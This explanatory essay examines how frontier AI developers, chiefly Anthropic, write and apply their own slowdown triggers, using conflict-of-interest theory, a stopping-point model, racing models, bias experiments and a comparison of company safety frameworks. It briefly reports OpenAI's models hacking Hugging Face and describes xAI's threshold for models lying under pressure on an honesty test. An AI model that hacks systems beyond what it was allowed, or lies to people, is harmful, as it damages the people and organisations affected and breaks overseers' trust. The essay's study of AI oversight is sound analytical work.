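# The referee-is-a-player problem: AI developers as judges of when to slow down

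## The problem and the six decisions in a slowdown rule

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also write most of the rules for when they must slow down. They test their own systems against those rules and decide what follows when a system crosses a line. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, is a clear example. Its safety policy contains a threshold for the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. In an amended share prospectus of 10 November 2026, when it was days away from selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Anthropic had written the threshold, held the data and decided that the threshold had been met, and it was still "evaluating the implications" for its own conduct.

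A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A slowdown rule is any commitment or law that sets out when AI development must slow, pause or change, and what then happens. Many of these rules are in frontier safety policies, documents in which a developer publishes its own triggers and responses. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023 and had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. A trigger is usually a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's covers AI systems that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For each threshold, the company lists precautions, such as filters on what the model will answer and defences against theft of the model. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),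 Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from stricter recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

The question of who applies such rules became urgent in 2026. OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and in September the heads of several frontier developers called for a slower pace. That left open who gets to decide when AI is moving too quickly, as CNA put it in *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*. In the United States, so far, it is mostly the developers who decide. The Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves, according to Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Very large sums now depend on their judgement. Anthropic's share offering raised $81.3 billion, TV3 reported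 in *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*, and the company had already committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual vocabulary comes from medicine. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the judgement is supposed to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a trial. The secondary interest is something else the person judging stands to gain.

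An Institute of Medicine committee later built on Thompson's work in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, replacing "tendency" with "risk" in his definition. Under the committee's definition, a conflict exists as soon as circumstances create the risk, whether or not anyone's judgement is actually affected. The committee also noted that most secondary interests, which include professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends, are legitimate and some are admirable. It explained that conflict rules concentrate on financial interests because they are easier to count and regulate, and did not claim that money corrupts people more than ambition does.

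Michael Davis, a philosopher of professional ethics, starts from the reliability of the person judging. He defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which a person's interest tends to interfere with "the proper exercise of his judgement in another's behalf". The legal volume *Conflict of Interest* reproduces this definition. A company that picks its launch dates to suit its own profits has no conflict in Davis's sense, because it isn't judging for anyone else. A frontier developer acquires one when it publishes a rule meant to protect the public and expects the public to rely on its findings. Anthropic has even written the duty into its corporate purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". So the primary interest in a slowdown rule is an accurate and timely judgement of danger. The secondary interests are revenue, the share price, a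 lead over rivals, and perhaps the renown of getting there first.

Lawyers have an older and blunter rule that no one should be judge in their own cause (*nemo judex in causa sua*). A judge who owns shares in one of the litigants steps aside, however honest she is, and nobody has to show that she would have ruled wrongly. Marc Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, complains that "conflict of interest" had a clear meaning in law and public policy long before Thompson and the Institute of Medicine tried to explain it, and the maxim gives his claim some support.

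Pointing out a conflict of interest therefore describes somebody's position, whereas accusing them of bad faith means claiming that they knew the right answer and gave another. Fung and Thompson reserve the word "corruption" for cases where secondary interests dominate, and they treat conflict rules as protection against that. People in a conflict often say they should be judged by their decisions, not their finances. The National Academies committee answered that most of the people a decision affects cannot assess it, and those who can may manage it only after the harm has happened. Many decisions are also close calls, with good reasons on each side, where outsiders have little to go on except whether they trust the person deciding. Findings about AI capability are often close calls too. Anthropic's threshold, for example, depended on whether a rate of progress was a little under or a little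 over double.

In *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, Davis uses the example of an engineer to distinguish incompetence from a lack of independence. She is incompetent if she takes on a job without knowing what her profession expects her to know. If she knows all of it but is under pressures or loyalties that make her less likely to do the job as a competent engineer would, she lacks independence. More expertise fixes only the first problem. Frontier developers probably understand their own models better than anyone else does, which is a serious argument for letting them do the testing, but that understanding doesn't make them more independent.

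Davis points out that someone who knows she has a conflict of interest may try so hard to be fair that she errs in the other direction, a complication that critics of the AI companies tend to skip. "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve," he writes. A developer anxious to look scrupulous could declare a threshold met too early. People usually expect it to declare too late, because it profits from delay, but the definition implies only that its judgement is less reliable than it would otherwise be.

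Regulatory capture occurs when interest groups gain control of a rule-maker. A developer that applies its own policy poses a different problem, because it is judging a matter in which it had a stake from the start. Capture becomes a concern once a public authority takes over a decision, so moving decisions to government may replace one problem with the other.

A conflict of interest is hardest to distinguish from what the National Academies committee calls a conflict of obligation, in which two duties both have a claim to come first. A doctor whose patient has a contagious disease, for example, owes the patient confidentiality but also has a duty to the people he might infect. Anthropic describes the choice to pause in much this way. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would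 lose their ability to do safety research. If that is correct, developers have a duty to continue, which competes with their duty not to build something dangerous. But continuing is also profitable, so an outsider cannot tell from the choice to continue whether it was made out of duty or for profit, and the people who made it may not be able to tell either.

### A worried founder and an unpaid evaluator

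In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities, and two months later his company was selling shares. According to Observer, he and his six co-founders would together control 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Astera reported in *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу* that, at the middle of the price range then offered, each of the seven would receive about 250 million dollars for the shares they sold and would keep about 3.2 percent of the main class of stock.

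Even if his fear is entirely sincere, he still has a conflict of interest when he rules on whether a threshold has been reached. His fear concerns what the rule protects, so it is not a secondary interest, and it may influence him more than the money does. But outsiders cannot measure the two influences, and conflict rules exist so that nobody has to try. Selling all his shares would not fully remove the conflict, because he would still have an interest in his position and recognition.

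Sincerity does affect how much harm the conflict is likely to do, and some conflicts are worth tolerating. Fung and Thompson warn that rules can count too many cases as conflicts, usually because the people who write them overlook the drawbacks of a prohibition. Barring everyone who holds equity in an AI company from its safety decisions could exclude many of the people who understand its systems. Davis accepts that a professional may carry on despite a conflict if it is not too serious and avoiding it would be too burdensome. His main condition is that the person whose interests are at stake must know about the conflict and agree to it, and for an AI developer that person is the public. The nearest thing to public consent is the American government's encouragement of self-policing, and how well informed that encouragement was depends on evidence that the developers control.

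METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, holds no shares in the developers it assesses and accepts no payment for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, though developers give it access and tokens (credit for running their models). Scripps News reported that METR was able to study the pace of Anthropic's research in 2026 because Anthropic invited it in. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had used that right and whether METR's findings relied heavily on the removed material.

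METR has no conflict of interest under a test that looks only at payment, but it does under Thompson's wider test. An evaluator that no developer invites has very little to evaluate, so METR has a reason to stay welcome. This conflict is milder than the founder's, because METR needs access to serve its primary purpose as well as its own standing. Its record in this review also counts in its favour. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed a warning threshold, although Anthropic had not declared this at the time. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers address the danger by excluding teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. METR's revenue does not depend on that work because donors fund it, but its reputation is harder to separate from its access.

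Apart from any conflict of interest, METR's terms of access are also a problem. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and, in the same post, "We redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both statements can be true, because an evaluator can be free to draw its own conclusions while someone else controls what it may examine and publish. Different terms of access would help with this, but more donations would not.

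### The six decisions

A slowdown rule contains six separate decisions, so asking whether developers should judge themselves is too coarse. Someone has to write the trigger, which specifies which capability matters and how much of it is too much. Someone has to measure that capability, which means choosing the tests, running them and deciding how hard to push a model for its best performance. Someone then has to turn the results into a finding, the official judgement of whether the trigger has been met. The results can leave a lot to judgement. For example, Anthropic's research threshold requires that progress double and that it be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and no test score can settle the second condition.

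After the finding, somebody decides the consequence, including when it starts, what it covers and when it ends. A pause might cover the training of new models, their use inside the company, their release to customers, or some combination of these, and whoever decides when it ends has as much power as whoever starts it. Anthropic, for instance, has promised to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but the promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Somebody also decides which evidence other people may see. Finally, somebody can amend the rule and so change how all the other decisions are made, which matters because a developer that is about to cross a line may be able to move it.

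The table shows who holds each decision under version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, in force from April 2026. Other developers' policies have their own offices and procedures. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that would elect a majority of Anthropic's board under the structure proposed for the share offering. A Risk Report is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, due every three to six months.

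| Decision | Who holds it | Check on the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the trigger | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves | Board consults the Trust |
| Measuring | Anthropic's own experts | Outside parties run some evaluations, "as appropriate" |
| Making the finding | Anthropic, in a Risk Report that the chief executive and the Officer approve | Board and Trust receive the report after approval |
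| Choosing the consequence | Chief executive and Officer | Board and Trust must also approve if the case for going on relies heavily on the risks that rivals pose anyway |
| Disclosing the evidence | Anthropic, which chooses what to redact | An outside reviewer must comment if the models cross the research threshold and the redactions are significant |
| Amending the rule | Chief executive and Officer propose, board approves | Board consults the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the changes |

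All six decisions rest with people inside Anthropic or on its board. The checks are useful, but several apply only after the fact, and Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only once it has concluded that its models cross the research threshold. A yearly third-party review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. Version 3.2, later the same month, strengthened the checks slightly by letting the Trust request an external review and approve the reviewer, according to Anthropic's list of policy versions (2026).

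Anthropic does not present this as the ideal. It writes in the same policy that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided which of them must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. For now, the case for leaving a decision with the developer rests largely on the developer's knowledge of its systems, and the six decisions need very different amounts of that knowledge. Testing a model well takes deep access and skill that few outsiders have. Approving a change to the rule requires some understanding of the systems, but much less of that understanding depends on working for the company that built them.

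## Why a developer may set its stopping point too high

Whoever sets the stopping point in a slowdown rule decides how much danger is worth accepting to continue. A developer could choose honestly, with a perfect estimate of the risk, and still set the point far too high for everyone else.

### A model of the stopping point

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to keep training a more capable model. Let p be the chance that continuing causes a disaster, and H the total harm the disaster would do. The developer gains G from continuing. If it stops while its rivals continue, it loses R, as customers, investors and staff move to them. In a disaster, the developer bears only a share s of the harm, through lawsuits, lost sales and a fall in its value, and others bear the rest.

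On average, going on is worth G − psH to the developer, and stopping alone is worth −R. It stops only when stopping is worth more, which means when

p > (G + R) / (sH)

Society's gain from going on, W, includes the benefits to customers as well as the developer's profit. Society also bears the whole of H. R drops out, because most of what one developer loses by stopping goes to its rivals. So society would want the developer to stop when

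p > W / H

Suppose s = 0.1 and, in billions of dollars, G = 10, R = 20, W = 20 and H = 10,000. Nobody has measured the real values, so these are only illustrative. The developer would stop when the risk passed 30/1,000, or 3%, while society would stop at 20/10,000, or 0.2%. At a risk of 1%, the developer would continue because it expects to lose $10 billion from a disaster but $30 billion from stopping. Society would expect to lose $100 billion from a disaster in return for a gain of $20 billion.

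Now suppose that all the rivals stop together. R falls to zero and the developer's stopping point falls to 1%, which is still five times society's. The agreement has removed the race and left the conflict of interest, since the developer still collects G and still passes nine-tenths of the harm to other people. (Some developers might even profit from a general slowdown.)

Public argument in 2026 has mostly been about the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described an emerging consensus in July that progress might soon require a slowdown but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. On these numbers the labs' concern is reasonable, because the race accounts for two of the three percentage points. But an agreement that ended the race would leave each developer's remaining incentive in place, and someone would still have to apply the agreement's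 terms.

The results change a lot if a developer's leaders care as much about harm to strangers as about harm to their own company, because s is then effectively 1.

| Situation | Calculation | Stops when the risk passes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops alone, bears a tenth of the harm | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| All rivals stop together | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| Developer stops alone, leaders count all the harm | 30 / 10,000 | 0.3% |
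| All rivals stop together, leaders count all the harm | 10 / 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Society | 20 / 10,000 | 0.2% |

Conscientious leaders bring the stopping point down further than an agreement between rivals does. In this model, then, the character of the people in charge matters, contrary to what some critics say. But conscience alone still leaves the developer's stopping point above society's 0.2%, and with R at 20, no value of s up to 1 would bring it down to that level. In the fourth row, the developer stops too early because its leaders count all of the harm but only their own company's part of the benefit. A developer's stopping point is too high only when (G + R)/s is larger than W, which seems likely, but not inevitable, for a company in a close race with a great deal of harm to pass on to others.

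Sincerity can also raise the stopping point. A leader who thinks a rival would be reckless with the technology will see losing to that rival as bad for the world. If this belief raises R from 20 to 200, a leader who counts all the harm stops at 2.1%, almost as late as the selfish leader.

The model makes some strong assumptions. It treats the decision as a single choice between continuing and stopping, whereas a short pause would delay most of G and forfeit less of R. It also treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to the expected loss. People who think an irreversible catastrophe deserves an extra margin of safety would put society's stopping point below 0.2%.

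The most doubtful assumption is that stopping removes the danger. Suppose instead that the chance of disaster is 5% if the developer goes on and 4% if it stops while its rivals continue. Only the difference of one percentage point affects the choice. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer would still go on and society would still want it to stop. But if a careful developer's presence lowers the total risk, as Anthropic's argument for continuing implies, society should want it to go on too. Outsiders have trouble checking that argument because the developer usually supplies the evidence about how careful it is.

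### What racing adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race on its own, with several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team draws a capability at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

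When μ is small, cutting corners can decide the race, but when it is large, skill mostly does. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

They work through three cases that differ in what the teams know. In the simplest, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times its safety level. The reduction also slightly raises the chance of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n equal teams. The gain and the added risk balance when safety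 equals μ/(en). More teams therefore mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to cause a disaster by reducing its safety, while the advantage from doing so is as large as before.

The next table puts numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
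|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger because a team can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. In the model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the circumstances. Knowing everyone's can be safer where skill and enmity both matter little.

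Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. The paper still describes encouraging teams to merge as the most helpful way to change the number of competitors.

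Developers now publish test scores for each new model, so reality is probably closest to the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability. This complicates the argument for more disclosure, but the model concerns what rivals learn about each other's capabilities. An outside evaluator could examine a developer's safety evidence without revealing its capabilities to competitors. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreement.

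In this model, only the teams have anything at stake. When teams know nothing about capabilities, setting enmity to zero removes the danger, because a team that doesn't mind losing has no reason to cut corners and would lose everything it hoped for in a disaster. A real developer that stopped minding whether its rivals won could still pass most of the harm to the public.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, describe the race between developers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. They argue that developers might escape the race by cooperating, which each is more likely to do when it trusts the others to cooperate and when mutual cooperation brings large benefits. Cooperation is also more likely if a developer would lose little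 when others defect and gain little by exploiting a cautious rival, and if everyone would lose badly when nobody cooperates.

These conditions interact. In the earlier example, if the developer thinks there is an even chance that its rivals will stop, its expected loss from stopping falls from 20 to 10 and its stopping point falls from 3% to 2%. But if its rivals stop and it continues, it has the market to itself. If that would be worth an extra 20, the expected gain from continuing rises by 10 and the stopping point returns to 3%. Trusting rivals to stop is therefore not enough. The developer has to believe that they will stop if it stops and continue if it continues, a condition that Askell and colleagues add for games in which players respond to one another. To believe this, each side must be able to see what the other is doing.

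Askell and colleagues' analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, but they note research suggesting that late entrants to a market often do better. If that were true of AI, R would be small. They also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

They also ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though these companies too gain from getting to market quickly. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have already made established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. In the terms used here, these outside pressures raised s for those industries.

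### How honest people err in their own favour

So far we have assumed that the developer knows p exactly. In practice, its staff must estimate p from incomplete evidence, and experiments have studied how people estimate things in which they have a stake.

The best-known series of experiments used a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design of the 1995 version. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and guessed what a judge had awarded, earning a bonus if they came within $5,000 of the actual $30,560. They then tried to settle, and both paid legal fees if they delayed. Half of the participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and half learned it afterwards. Those who knew their side first settled less often.

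*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reran the case with 98 business students. In one group of pairs, who negotiated as usual, those playing the motorcyclist predicted an award $21,783 higher, on average, than those playing the driver, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. In the other pairs, the researchers asked each side to list the weaknesses in its own case before negotiating. Among these pairs, the gap was $4,676 and 4% failed to settle. In the team's earlier work, warning people about the bias had no effect. Those warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

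*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information and reports a similar pattern in negotiations between Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards. The size of the effect is uncertain, however. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. A Bayesian analysis of the old and new data combined gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still regard the replication as successful, and it supported the proposed mechanism, in which people give more weight to the legal arguments that favour their side.

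Auditors are a closer comparison for AI developers, because an auditor's job is to judge impartially. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professionals from a Big Four accounting firm five difficult cases with no clear answer in the accounting rules. Half read that the company under examination had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is modest, the cases were hypothetical, and the difference in the auditors' own valuations, a second measure, was not statistically significant. But the auditors had strong reasons to guard against bias, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a conviction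 for obstructing justice.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues tested whether people believe their own biased reports. They put 112 members of the public into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and gave them all the same information about a company for sale. Each agent made a public report, then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned extra money if it was close to an expert panel's. The panel had valued the company at $14 million. On average, sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents had nothing to gain from skewing these private figures, so they had presumably come to believe them. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimate by about $0.13 million, but they were $4.2 million below the experts.

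The researchers found no detectable difference between the private valuations of agents on a fixed fee and those of agents on commission. Both groups leaned towards their client. With only 56 agents across six conditions, the experiment could have missed an effect of pay, but it suggests that working for a side may be enough to bias someone. If so, barring a developer's safety staff from owning shares would remove one source of bias, but working for the developer could still bias them. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the general process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

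None of these experiments involved AI developers, who could be more or less biased than the participants were. The participants held their roles for about an hour and had a few dollars at stake, whereas a developer's employees have spent years working for it and may own a lot of its stock. On the other hand, some employees joined because they were worried about the technology, and colleagues can challenge their estimates. A developer can also benefit from an alarming finding, since reporting that a model is dangerously capable advertises its abilities.

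A bias towards the company would still worsen the problem in the stopping-point model. If a developer honestly estimates the risk at half its true level, it will stop at a true risk of 6% when it means to stop at 3%. Even if all its rivals stopped at the same time, it would stop at 2%, ten times society's stopping point.

### Choosing among methods

Staff can usually measure the same thing in several reasonable ways, so even a small preference can affect what they find. Suppose that a capability sits exactly on a threshold, so that each honest estimate has an even chance of falling below it. With three independent estimates, the chance that all three fall above is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one falls below is 87.5%. With five estimates, it is about 97%. A team that prefers a result below the threshold will therefore usually have a reasonable method that supports it,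 and can reach that result without falsifying anything. The team only has to find that method slightly more convincing than the others, and the experiments suggest that people do this without noticing.

The effect is also large when the capability is clearly over the line. If three independent estimates each have only a 20% chance of falling below it, at least one does so 49% of the time. In practice, estimates often share data and assumptions, which makes their errors similar and reduces these figures. If all three always agreed, the chance of at least one falling below the line would be the same as for a single estimate.

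A developer can remove most of this freedom by choosing the method before it sees any results, or by committing to the middle of the three estimates. The middle estimate falls below the line half the time in the first example and about 10% of the time in the second. Babcock's results suggest another easy precaution, which is to have the staff, before they decide, write out the strongest case that the threshold has been met. These measures improve the estimate of p, but they don't correct a stopping point that was set too high.

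### How far the counterweights reach

A developer that causes harm may face lawsuits and lose customers and staff. These pressures can be strong for ordinary failures. If a faulty product does $50 million of damage to identifiable customers, a large developer can pay for all of it and will probably lose business as well, so s may be close to 1.

Catastrophes are different, because a company can't lose more than it has. Askell and colleagues point out that if a company's ability to pay caps the cost of a catastrophe, it will probably give such risks too little weight. Suppose the 1,000 that the developer stands to lose in the example, a tenth of 10,000, is everything it has. If H were ten times larger, the developer would still lose 1,000 and still stop at 3%, while society's stopping point would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%, because s would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. Liability therefore does less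 to restrain developers in the very cases that slowdown rules are meant for. Compulsory insurance could raise s somewhat, though the largest harms might be more than an insurer could pay for too.

Courts would also have to trace the harm to one company and enforce a judgment after a disaster, and future generations can't sue. A ruined reputation, like legal liability, can cost a company at most its whole value. Reputational pressure also depends on customers being able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and Askell and colleagues doubt that most can. The people who run a developer would suffer in a global catastrophe too, which surely influences some of them, but their own loss would be a tiny part of the total.

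Staff can penalize a developer before any disaster happens. If employees would resign over a decision to go on, the developer gains less from that decision, but s doesn't change. Losing staff worth 10 would lower the stopping point in the example from 3% to 2%. To lower it to society's 0.2%, the developer would have to lose staff worth 28, nearly as much as it stands to lose by stopping. Employees also can't object to a decision they don't know about, and many of them hold shares in the company. Those who leave for a rival may make the race worse.

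In the largest show of concern by AI company staff in 2026, more than 1,200 employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. The signers did not threaten to leave. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. If governments met the signers' demand, R would fall, but no developer would bear more of the harm.

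## Who writes the trigger, and who may rewrite it

Suppose AI tools doubled a developer's pace of progress for a year. That would meet a trigger at Anthropic. It would fall short of OpenAI's nearest equivalent, which requires a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Nobody outside Google DeepMind could say whether it would meet that company's trigger. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling as an example of what would count. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that the company had cut the example from version 3.0, of September 2025, which refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

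*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's triggers can describe the same amount of extra progress. Under Anthropic's, twelve months at double speed produce 24 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. Under OpenAI's, three months at five times the usual speed produce 15 months' worth, also 12 more than usual. But OpenAI's trigger requires that extra progress in a quarter of the time, so only more capable systems would set it off.

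Each developer wrote its own trigger and can change it. The table, which relies mostly on Stelling and colleagues, covers five of the twelve companies they studied.

| Developer | Who is in charge of the policy | One of its triggers | What loosens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, board approves | AI doubles the pace of progress | The strictest measures are recommendations to the whole industry |
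| OpenAI | A group of its leaders advises, top leadership decides, a board committee can reverse the decision | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky system |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Progress accelerates substantially | A release may add a little to the risk that rivals already pose |
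| xAI | No committee named | A model lies at least half the time on an honesty test | xAI "may" act, and may decide that benefits outweigh the risk |
| Meta | A leadership team | A model would "uniquely enable" a listed threat | The trigger doesn't apply if the threat is already possible without the model |

Stelling and colleagues found that only one of the twelve companies, Anthropic, had a clear oversight body beyond its own board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

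Whoever drafts a trigger also decides how bad a disaster has to be before it counts. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI focuses on events with more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's financial figure is more than a hundred times the state's. Companies could have good reasons for these differences, but Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had documented a process for deciding how much risk to accept, and almost none had sought outside guidance on it.

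### Dangers left out

A drafter can also leave a danger out. OpenAI's first framework, which OpenAI (2023) called "a living document", had a threshold for models persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dropped persuasion because it didn't fit the company's new definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets California and EU law, and that document has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation". The two categories may not match exactly, but OpenAI seems to have restored roughly what it had removed because of the law.

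Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold in April 2026, and Anterola and colleagues show what difference this made. Version 2.2 had described dangerous cyber capabilities but said that the right threshold was not yet clear, and version 3.0 dropped the category. That April, OpenAI and Anthropic released strong models 16 days apart. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished six. OpenAI classified its model as "High" in cyber capability, which brought in extra safeguards. Anthropic's policy required no extra safeguards for the more capable model, though Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily.

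OpenAI was still using its cyber thresholds that summer. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the highest one.

### An exact trigger can still be lax

xAI's triggers contain some of the most exact numbers of all. Its models must lie less than one time in two on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Stelling and colleagues praised the clarity of the figure but found no reasoning to connect it with the danger in question, which is people losing control of an AI system. It is also unclear whether xAI takes the measurement before or after adding safeguards.

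The consequence is much vaguer than the test. If xAI determines that running a system would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the chance of a catastrophe, it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". That leaves xAI to judge whether the danger exists, whether it is justified, and whether to act. Even so, xAI scored 50% for its commitment to halt, tying with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for the highest score among the twelve companies.

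Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

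These scores measure whether a policy describes a process, regardless of the quality of that process, so a precise threshold set far too high would score well. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, before the rewrite, and SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. The order in the middle is also uncertain, since another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative, because some company has already published each of the better provisions, so a developer can't easily claim that they are impossible to write.

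*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, makes a related complaint about the second version of the framework. It credits OpenAI with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but says the company never states how sure it must be that a safeguard works. OpenAI's promise to use adequate safeguards then depends on what it later considers adequate.

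### What happened to Anthropic's pledge

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to pause. That version mentioned planning for a pause and required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model reached a dangerous level.

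After a year, Anthropic published a list of its own shortfalls, which few companies do. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area its tests were not designed to establish the required margin because its methods could not predict capabilities that precisely. These problems were real, but after missing the deadline, Anthropic itself extended the interval between tests from three months to six in the next version of its policy.

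In version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic still committed to pausing the training of more capable models if safeguards fell short. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic explained this change at length, and that they had not seen xAI or Google DeepMind do the same when weakening their policies.

One Anthropic employee argued in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company's pledge had been weaker since 2023 than many people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. On this account, the company broke no promise in 2026, though the employee conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

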